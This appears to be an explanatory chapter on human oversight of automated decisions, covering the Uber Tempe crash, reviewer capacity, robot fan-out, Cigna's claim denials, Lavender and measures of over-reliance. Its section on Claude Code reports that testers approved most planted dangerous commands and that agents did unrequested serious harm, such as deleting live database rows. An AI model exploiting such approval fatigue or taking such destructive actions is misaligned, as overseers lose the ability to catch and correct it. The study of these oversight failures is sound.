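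### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

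| Seconds before impact | The car's driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and between a stationary path and one along the next lane | Still looking down |
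| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision that steering can no longer avoid; suppresses braking for one second without an alert | Still looking down |
| 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at about this time |
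| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken over |
| 0.02 | Disengages at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The system had tracked the pedestrian for more than five seconds without working out that she was crossing, because it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had made the system suppress braking for one second because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the operator was supposed to recognise the danger and take over unprompted.

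Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared. At 44 mph, it therefore had to be braking fully about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop short of the pedestrian. The alert came 0.9 seconds after that point, so an operator who relied on it could not have stopped the car in time.

An operator watching the road would have had much longer to react. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour as the crash found that a person could see considerably better than suggested by the dashboard video, which shows the pedestrian only about two seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

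Instead, phone records showed that the operator was streaming a television programme. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. The NTSB called this kind of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber, which had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the recordings of operators. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging, so she could respond when she had a clear signal and enough time.

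Uber's system had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, 1.4 seconds before full braking had to begin. Urgent takeovers take 2.25 seconds on average, so the warning alone would probably have come too late for most distracted drivers to stop. The automatic brakes avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations, even if the driver did nothing, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but they suggest that automatic braking would have protected the pedestrian better than asking the operator to react faster.

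### Deadlines that nobody can move and deadlines that somebody chose

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish an inherent shortage of time from one that an organisation induces by making people keep pace with a machine. You can tell them apart by asking what would happen if the reviewer took twice as long. If a missile would land in the meantime, the shortage is inherent. If the only result would be a longer queue, someone in the organisation created the shortage and can ease it.

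Missile defence is the clearest case where the shortage of time is inherent. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, expect hypersonic weapons to push decision times towards zero. They generally prefer requiring the operator's approval to giving the operator a veto, because giving consent keeps the operator engaged, but they make an exception when almost no time is left.

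Nuclear early warning allows more time, but a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders longer to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that even a very accurate system may occasionally report an attack that isn't happening. Since a false report could start a nuclear war, people would have to check each alert, which takes longer when the system is opaque. If the AI raised the alarm three minutes sooner but added five minutes of checking, leaders would have two minutes less to decide. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much extra checking AI would require, and Amoroso and colleagues give no measurements of that.

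Their example of an induced shortage of time is Israel's reported use of Lavender and similar systems in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, just to make sure the target was male. Another said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Some targets move and the chance to strike them can pass, which could justify a deadline in a particular case, but not a performance measure that rewards approving more targets.

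Many organisations have milder versions of this problem. A manager who expects an analyst to clear 60 cases an hour has set a limit of one minute per case, even if each customer could wait until the next day. It is worth checking whether the target is necessary before redesigning the screen or training the analyst to work faster.

### What to do when the sum does not fit

**Earlier warning** adds time at the start. Liang and colleagues propose setting the warning time at the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the average takeover took 2.65 seconds and the recommended warning times left a further 6.00 seconds. These recommended times are only a rough guide, because researchers could recommend only the intervals they had tested. To give 8.65 seconds of warning, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would have to detect the obstacle about 260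 metres away. The long-range radar on the Tempe car reached 180 metres, or six seconds at that speed.

Better sensors cost money, and a system that looks further ahead has to predict more, so it will tend to raise more false alarms. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, extra warning does little for safety and may make drivers less alert.

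**Slowing the process** can give a person much more time to intervene. If the car in the example travels at 20 metres per second instead of 30, it reaches the obstacle in six seconds and needs only 22 metres to stop. The driver now has 4.9 seconds to respond instead of 2.3, so cutting the speed by a third more than doubles the time available, though the journey takes 50% longer. A bank that holds suspicious payments overnight gives its analysts time to phone customers, but it also delays honest buyers. When the organisation created the shortage of time, slowing down is usually the first thing to try, since the main loss is output.

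**A safe default** determines what happens if nobody answers before the veto window closes. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator experiment on drivers who had been allowed to sleep while the car drove. The car raised the seat, asked the driver to take over and counted down 30 seconds, after which it came to a standstill, so it did not need every driver to wake up in time. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites two studies that recommend stopping the car without asking the driver at all, because in some situations drivers can hardly ever regain stable control. It also cites a study in which some drivers braked and then did nothing else to avoid a collision.

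The default action, taken when nobody intervenes in time, can also cause harm. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a held payment may cause somebody to lose a flat. If reviewers often run out of time, most decisions are made by default, and errors in the default deserve as much scrutiny as the system's. Some decisions have no safe default. When a defence system warns of an incoming rocket, holding fire may kill people on the ground, but firing at a false target may bring down an airliner.

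**Limits set in advance** remove the need for a quick human response, as in the bank's human-initiated weekend run. But the fraud manager no longer judges each case on its facts, so tight limits will block some useful actions and loose ones will let more mistakes through. If the limits are wrong, the system can repeat the same mistake all weekend before anybody reads the log.

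## How to work out how many decisions a person can review

A reviewer who has time to judge one decision may still not have time for all the decisions the system sends. The number they can examine properly in a given time is their review capacity. A short sum shows how many reviewers an organisation needs:

*reviewers needed = decisions per hour × seconds per proper review ÷ 3,600*

Suppose a bank's fraud model raises 120 alerts an hour, and an analyst needs 40 seconds for each alert to read the account history and decide. That is 4,800 seconds of work an hour, and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so the bank needs 1.33 analysts before allowing for breaks or busy periods. A lone analyst has at most 30 seconds per alert. The manager may not notice the problem, because an analyst who skips part of each review can still clear every alert by the end of the shift.

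The hardest figure to get right is the time for a proper review. If the bank times its analysts while they are rushing, it will conclude that it has enough of them. It should instead time people who have no queue and who reliably find the errors in cases where the bank already knows the answer. The average can also mislead. If nine alerts in ten take 20 seconds and the tenth takes 220 because the analyst has to phone the customer, the average is still 40 seconds. An analyst under pressure saves the most time by skipping the call, but the cases that need a call are probably the ones that most need a person.

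### Why queues form before a reviewer is fully busy

If the lone analyst insists on 40 seconds per alert, they clear 90 an hour and fall behind by 30. After eight hours, 240 alerts are waiting.

A queue can also form when the analyst has enough time on average, because alerts arrive unevenly. The analyst can't use quiet periods to review alerts that haven't arrived yet, and a busier analyst has fewer gaps to catch up after a burst. In the simplest standard queueing model, where alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by *load ÷ (1 − load)*, where load is the share of the analyst's time that reviews take up.

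| Alerts per hour, at 40 seconds each | Load on one analyst | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50% | 40 seconds |
| 72 | 80% | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 81 | 90% | 6 minutes |
| 88 | 98% | 29 minutes |

Going from 81 to 88 alerts an hour adds less than 9% to the work but makes the wait almost five times as long. At 90 alerts an hour, the queue grows without limit. Steadier arrivals or more uniform review times would shorten waits, but waits would still rise steeply near full load.

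If two analysts share the 120 alerts an hour, each is busy two-thirds of the time and the average wait is 32 seconds. The wait does no harm if payments stay in the queue until somebody decides. If payments go out after a 60-second veto window, the wait and the review together take 72 seconds on average, so the typical payment leaves before the analyst has finished. Waiting counts against the deadline just as slow reading does, so an organisation with short deadlines has to pay for reviewers who are idle much of the time.

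### Supervising several machines at once

A person who supervises robots or drones divides their attention among machines that mostly work by themselves. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once the fan-out, and estimate it as follows:

*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort*

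Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while the person ignores it. Interaction effort is roughly how long the person spends on the robot each time they attend to it. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention, each cycle takes 100 seconds. The fan-out, or number of drones one person can handle, is then 100 ÷ 10, which is ten. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one.

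The real limit is usually lower, because interaction effort grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide this effort into choosing which robot needs help, recalling that robot's situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. The first two steps take longer with more robots to keep in mind. When they had people search simulated mazes, the average fan-out was 1.5 for simple robots in a cluttered maze and 9.1 for robots that planned their own routes in a more open one. Tripling the speed of the simple robots cut their fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, meaning people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. A smaller display that made people scroll raised interaction effort by 25% to 46%.

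Neglect time also depends on trust. Olsen and Wood first measured it by leaving robots alone until they got stuck. They found that this overestimated how long users would leave the robots alone, partly because users did not trust them to solve small problems. Over-trust could have the opposite effect, because an operator who wrongly thinks a drone is fine will leave it for longer and seem able to handle more drones.

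Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added the time that machines spend waiting for a person to the calculation. A drone may wait while the operator deals with another one or works out what is happening, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Including these waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems were the largest cause. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator handled only exceptions, the cut was 36%. In the ten-drone example, these reductions would leave three and six drones respectively.

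Capacity may also depend on what the operator was doing a moment earlier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, people tended to report a higher workload than when it stayed the same. Taking two drones away from a struggling operator may therefore reduce their workload less than expected. These are self-reports from a small group doing a very simple task, so they justify little more than testing operators under changing loads.

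Large fan-out figures usually depend on grouping. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes field exercises run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one commander directed a swarm of ground robots and drones through a virtual-reality headset. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software could pick the vehicles. A plan written beforehand divided the mission into phases, and the commander signalled the start of each. The commanders completed their missions, although their estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold.

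The commander was in the loop for starting a tactic but did not approve each robot's movements within it. The exercises are good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots in groups, but they don't show that a person can review the decisions of 100 robots. When calculating capacity, an auditor should count the decisions that need a person's judgement, however many machines carry them out.

### Why people catch less as they go on

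People get worse at catching errors as they review more decisions in a day, but the calculation counts an analyst's two-hundredth review the same as the first. The decline has several causes, which call for different remedies.

The **vigilance decrement** is the decline in people's ability to notice rare signals as they keep watching for them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s by asking people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more double jumps after the first half-hour. Rotating the people on watch helps because the decline depends on how long each person has been watching.

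People also miss a larger share of **rare targets** than common ones, even when they aren't tired. A searcher who seldom finds anything expects to find nothing and stops looking sooner. If the fraud model makes one mistake in a thousand decisions, an analyst who always agrees with it is right 999 times and has little reason to change. Improving the model reduces the number of mistakes, but it can also make the reviewer less likely to catch those that remain.

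**Approval fatigue** is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many approval requests. Unlike someone watching a dial, the approver must respond every time, and clicking "approve" can become a habit. A break may help, but sending fewer requests addresses the cause more directly.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published the results of a large recent test of approval requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses the results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so the company had an interest in the outcome.

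A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, the text of one routine permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

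The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published figures give the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that the check missed, people caught only six. If they had caught these at the same rate as commands overall, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the check were apparently also harder for people to recognise. Adding the decisions of more than a thousand people to the check raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, counting a command as stopped if either the person or the check blocked it. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests might examine them more carefully, but Anthropic did not report testing this.

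Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the command's timing was randomized. The testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

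Testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Fatigue can't explain most of those failures, so shorter sessions alone would not have made the review reliable.

### What people approve in their own work

Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of individual permission requests. Anthropic thinks many users click through by reflex. We can't tell this from the approval rate alone, because most commands are safe and an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

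The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. A plan comes up less often than a command, covers more work, and describes it in terms the user can judge. But a user may reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't show that people would notice a danger hidden in one.

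Many users have reduced the number of permission requests they get. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow programs such as Python to run whatever code the agent gives them, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. These users have taken themselves out of the loop, and some of them probably don't realise how much their rule allows.

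This doesn't always mean that they have stopped paying attention. An earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often (Digital Watch, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*). Blockchain News reports that the share of sessions on full automatic approval rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% by their 750th session, while interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns. Some users seem to have moved deliberately from approving each step to supervising the work. The interruptions show that users are active, but they don't measure what share of the agent's mistakes users catch.

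### What a test with nothing at stake can show

The 13.6% catch rate could be too low, because Anthropic's testers had no code of their own to lose and some may have assumed that a test environment couldn't do any damage. Olsen and Wood had a similar problem in their robot experiments. Some paid participants just put in the time to collect their money, so the results understated what they could do. When Olsen and Wood turned the task into a race with cash prizes, fan-out became much higher and more uniform.

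Other features of the test could have made people look better than they are. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake may look like ordinary work. It is hard to say whether the test made people look better or worse overall, so 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate of the catch rate for other developers. The test does show that a person asked for approval may not stop even an obvious danger.

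Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These users had something to lose, which answers the main objection to the experiment. But they chose their own settings and may have been doing different kinds of work, so the gap can't be attributed to the kind of approval alone.

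Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This is reasonable if such requests are few and the reviewer knows what is at risk, but much less convincing if they arrive among hundreds of routine ones. An organisation can check whether its reviewers are catching mistakes by planting harmless errors in their real work.

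### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to decide whether to pay for certain tests and treatments. Software compares the procedure code with the patient's diagnosis and flags any mismatch, and a company doctor signs the denial. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees described signing denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one former doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

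At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a doctor spent three minutes reading each file, the same denials would take 15,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 47 doctors for two months. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, which allows 9.5 seconds per claim over 40 eight-hour days with no other work. An auditor could have known from the monthly totals alone that nobody was studying these files.

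The executive who developed the system told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. The system was designed to run with too few doctors for full reviews, because fully reviewing a claim for a cheap test could cost more than the claim itself.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed the patient had a deficiency. Cigna said the test was not medically necessary and upheld the denial on appeal, but an outside doctor overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so it could not rely on patients to find the mistakes its doctors had no time to catch.

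Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. On a page answering the criticism, Cigna adds that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, that medical directors review the mismatches, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

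These replies matter for judging the harm, but Cigna gave no other figure for the time its doctors spend on a denial. The company also says PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm, and Cigna (2025) repeated the second claim in a court filing. The distinction doesn't affect review capacity, because a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can't check them, whether they come from a neural network or a list of codes.

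The courts have not settled the dispute. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action proceed, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the trial is due in November 2027.

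### Twenty seconds per target

The number of targets to review may not fully explain why reviews were so short in the reported use of Lavender in Gaza. One user of the system said that 36,000 more targets were always waiting, but another, an Israeli officer, described handling dozens a day and spending about 20 seconds on each. At that rate, even 60 targets would take only 20 minutes. An eight-hour day would allow eight minutes for each of them.

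The officer may have had other duties, and some targets could not wait. But if these accounts are accurate, the number of targets each officer approved doesn't explain the 20 seconds. The pressure to produce more targets, which other sources described, explains it better. At eight minutes each, 20 officers could have reviewed a list of 36,000 in 30 eight-hour days. Eight minutes may not be enough to decide whether to kill someone, but the army could have chosen to allow that much time.

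The review could also catch very few errors. Amoroso and colleagues cite reports that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. An officer who checks only that the target is male can't tell when the system has wrongly marked a man as a militant.

The Israeli military disputed these accounts in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. That requirement doesn't show how long the examinations took. Records of when each officer opened and approved a target could show that, but outsiders have only the anonymous accounts and the military's denial.

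### Will people in machine-speed command systems stop deciding?

Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, see Lavender as an early example of a general problem. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* is named after a scene in the American comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. They hide the ones they miss in their mouths and clothes, and the supervisor, seeing no unwrapped chocolates, orders the belt to go faster.

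Hill and Gerras argue that AI will make warfare faster and more complex until decisions arrive more quickly than people can make them. Commanders won't be able to slow the pace, and those who fall behind will cope, perhaps by bundling many small decisions into one approval, deferring to the AI's recommendations, or changing the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. A system that is officially human-in-the-loop would then work as a human-on-the-loop system. Hill and Gerras conclude that military AI that can kill without human intervention is probably inevitable, and that it might make more compassionate choices than a person working with AI.

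Civilian evidence supports much of what they predict about behaviour. Former Cigna doctors described bundling cases. Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, and the Lavender officer called himself a stamp of approval. Claude Code users wrote rules to stop the approval requests, which they were allowed to do. Managers can also be as easily satisfied as the supervisor in the comedy, because the count of cleared cases is the same whether or not anyone read them.

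The evidence fits their explanation less well. They blame time pressure that nobody can reduce, but Cigna's patients had already received treatment, and the company could have hired more doctors or paid the small claims without review. A coding agent that asks for permission normally waits for the answer. In these cases people bundled decisions and deferred to the machine because of cost, habit or the way their managers judged them. These causes would probably operate in a command system too, even when there was plenty of time, but an organisation can change them without handing the decision to a machine.

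Bundling is also less harmful when designers plan for it. The swarm commander in the DARPA exercises approved tactics for whole groups of robots, and everyone involved knew what that approval covered. An officer who secretly approves 50 targets with one click appears to have made 50 separate judgements. Hill and Gerras are right that both the commander and the officer give up control over individual decisions, but planned bundling lets an organisation set limits on each group and test the system within them.

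Their argument is strongest for missile defence and similar combat, where the deadline is real and extra reviewers can't give any one decision more time. None of the civilian cases tests the argument under those conditions. Where decisions can wait, an organisation can respond to the capacity sum by slowing the flow of decisions, adding reviewers, or sending them only the decisions that need a person, which are choices the women at the conveyor belt didn't have.

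## How to measure over-trust in an AI system's advice

A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers, including Claude Code's users, are paying attention. If a bank's fraud model is right in 98 of 100 cases, an analyst who checks every case and makes no mistakes will agree with it 98 times and correct both errors, while one who approves everything unread will agree 100 times and miss them.

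An auditor therefore needs enough cases where the model was wrong. At 98% accuracy, finding 20 mistakes takes about 1,000 cases, which is one reason for planting errors. Counting how often people accept the mistakes measures over-reliance, but finding out whether over-trust caused it takes more work.

### Four measures and what they miss

Researchers haven't agreed on a standard measure of over-trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that they measured reliance in several ways. The review left out studies that reported only how accurate people were, how often they agreed with the AI or how often they switched to its answer. None of those figures shows whether people relied on the AI when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong.

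Two rates do show this:

*over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ wrong advice given*

*under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ right advice given*

The catch rate is 100% minus the over-reliance rate. If reviewers record a judgement before they see the advice, the auditor can also work out how often wrong advice spoils a correct judgement:

*overturn rate = correct first judgements changed after wrong advice ÷ correct first judgements followed by wrong advice*

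Suppose two analysts judge the same 100 payments as fraudulent or genuine, then see a model's advice and make a final decision. The advice is correct for 80 payments and wrong for 20.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Agreement with the model | 88% | 88% |
| Over-reliance rate | 40% | 90% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 12.5% |
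| Correct first judgements followed by wrong advice | 15 | 15 |
| Of these, changed to the wrong answer | 3 | 13 |
| Overturn rate | 20% | 87% |
| Correct final decisions, out of 100 | 92 | 72 |

The analysts agree with the model equally often. But the model alone gets 80 payments right, so Analyst A improves on its results and Analyst B makes them worse.

An analyst who rejected all advice would have an over-reliance rate of zero, so the rate is hard to interpret without the under-reliance rate. Under-reliance can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

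The over-reliance rate also includes mistakes that the advice didn't cause. Both analysts had made the model's mistake in five of the 20 cases before they saw its advice. In a real experiment, this share can be large. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them real and half computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from a human, and half the predictions were wrong. People in the AI group agreed with an average of 17.9 of the 40 wrong predictions, an over-reliance rate of 45%. But in an earlier study, people who judged such faces without any guidance were wrong 33% of the time. At that rate, they would have made about 13 of the 40 mistakes without the advice, so it seems to have added only about five.

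People who ignore guidance can still agree with more of its right predictions than its wrong ones. This weakens the conclusion of Pearson and colleagues, who inferred from such a difference that people used the guidance strategically. Participants agreed with 30.5 of the 40 right predictions and 13 fewer of the wrong ones. Someone who ignored the guidance and was right 67% of the time would agree with about 27 right predictions and 13 wrong ones, a difference of 14. Participants' overall accuracy was 66%, no better than without guidance.

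The overturn rate excludes mistakes people made before seeing the AI's advice, but measuring it requires asking for a first judgement, which changes the task. An analyst who has to give one has already read the case, whereas in ordinary work the model's score may be the first thing on the screen. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used this step-by-step design, so they may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary work. The overturn rate also works poorly for omission errors, in which no alert appears and the reviewer may never form a judgement.

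For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. It would be zero if the pathologist had ignored the advice and one if they had adopted it completely.

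The weight measures how far the advice moved someone, but not whether they should have moved. If the true figure is 55%, the pathologist has cut their error from 15 points to five. If it is 40%, they have abandoned a correct estimate. The researcher therefore has to calculate the weight separately for good and bad advice. The formula is also undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is zero.

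All of these measures are imprecise when wrong advice is rare. Analyst A accepted eight of 20 wrong outputs, but with so few cases, the analyst's long-run rate of accepting wrong outputs could plausibly be from 19% to 64%.

### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

People are poor at reporting their own reliance, so asking reviewers how much they trust the system is an easier but unreliable measure. In the face experiment, some participants said they had always used the guidance, and they would have agreed with all 80 predictions if that were true. They agreed with 49.7 on average, barely more than the 47.9 among people who said they had used it sometimes.

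Groups with similar trust scores can also behave differently. Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft-identification test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The groups' average scores on an index of trust in AI were almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.59, but the public switched to the AI's wrong answers more than twice as often as the cadets.

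A high trust score may also have little to do with how reliable the system is. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, without having assessed its advice. People who follow advice may also attribute the choice to their own reasoning. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, many participants who received moral advice from a robot wrote that they distrusted it. Those who did what it recommended gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Their answers can't show whether they would have chosen differently without the robot.

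In the face experiment, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones when the guidance supposedly came from an AI. Among the cadets and the public, however, attitudes to AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. An organisation might use an attitude questionnaire to decide which reviewers to test first, but it can't use one to predict how many wrong outputs they will accept.

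### Three explanations and what they predict

If people over-rely on a system mainly to save effort, reviewers will not open the evidence, and they will make more mistakes when the evidence is harder to find. We would also expect them to over-rely on a person's advice about as much as a machine's, since both save the same work.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, mention experiments that don't fit this account in its simplest form, because some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. These people may have saved effort by thinking less about the information rather than by looking at less of it, but that is much harder to observe.

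Another explanation is that people overestimate the system's reliability, often after a run of successes. A system that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right, so a reviewer who has seen 20 correct outputs can't tell whether it errs once in 20 cases or almost never. If this explanation is right, people will check less as successes accumulate and more after they see a failure. They will also over-rely more on consistently accurate systems, as a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found.

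*The Development of Overtrust* describes an experiment in which participants imagined going on holiday while a robot fed their cat. They could phone to check on the feeding, but they would miss a jungle trip if they did. After several successful feedings, the robot failed. Someone who stopped phoning might have become too confident in the robot, or might just have wanted to go on the trip. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to independently vary the number of successes and what participants give up by checking.

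People can also overestimate a system before they use it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. An explanation of why the aid might make mistakes raised participants' trust in it, even though they had been told it made twice as many errors as they did.

People may over-trust a system to save effort or because they overestimate its reliability, depending on the conditions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka and her co-workers found that believing computers are superior strongly predicted obedience when the contradicting information was easy to see, but that attention and effort mattered more when it was harder to obtain.

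A third explanation is that following the machine shifts responsibility away from the person. If so, people will follow a system they doubt when they expect more blame for wrongly overriding it than for wrongly following it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues also report that doctors who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a US system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, can get a reputation as "overprescribers" and even lose their licence.

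Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this kind of deference to institutional incentives rather than automation bias. The two causes call for different remedies, but the wrong output takes effect either way. Volunteers in a laboratory rarely face blame, so experiments are likely to miss deference caused by institutional incentives, even if it is common at work.

An auditor can check for each cause of over-trust. The system's logs may show whether reviewers opened the evidence. The auditor can ask reviewers how many of the next 100 outputs they expect to be wrong, then compare their answers with the system's past error rate. To find out whether reviewers are blamed for mistaken overrides, the auditor can check what happened to the last few people who made one.

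### Wrong alerts and faulty diagnoses

Much of the early evidence came from experiments in flight simulators, including the 1992 engine-fire study, which compared pilots who had an automated checklist with pilots who had a traditional one.

Lyell and colleagues made a similar comparison for prescriptions. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients on a simulated computer system. Each patient's list of medicines included a harmful one, and one of these was potentially lethal. The system raised a correct alert for some patients and had no alerts for others. For some, it missed the harmful medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

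| Share of cases | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the harmful medicine (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student withheld a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students missed about half of the harmful medicines when they worked without the alert system, so over-reliance explains only part of the 77.8%. The system's failure to warn them added 28.7 percentage points. By contrast, nearly all the commission errors they made when they received false alerts were due to those alerts.

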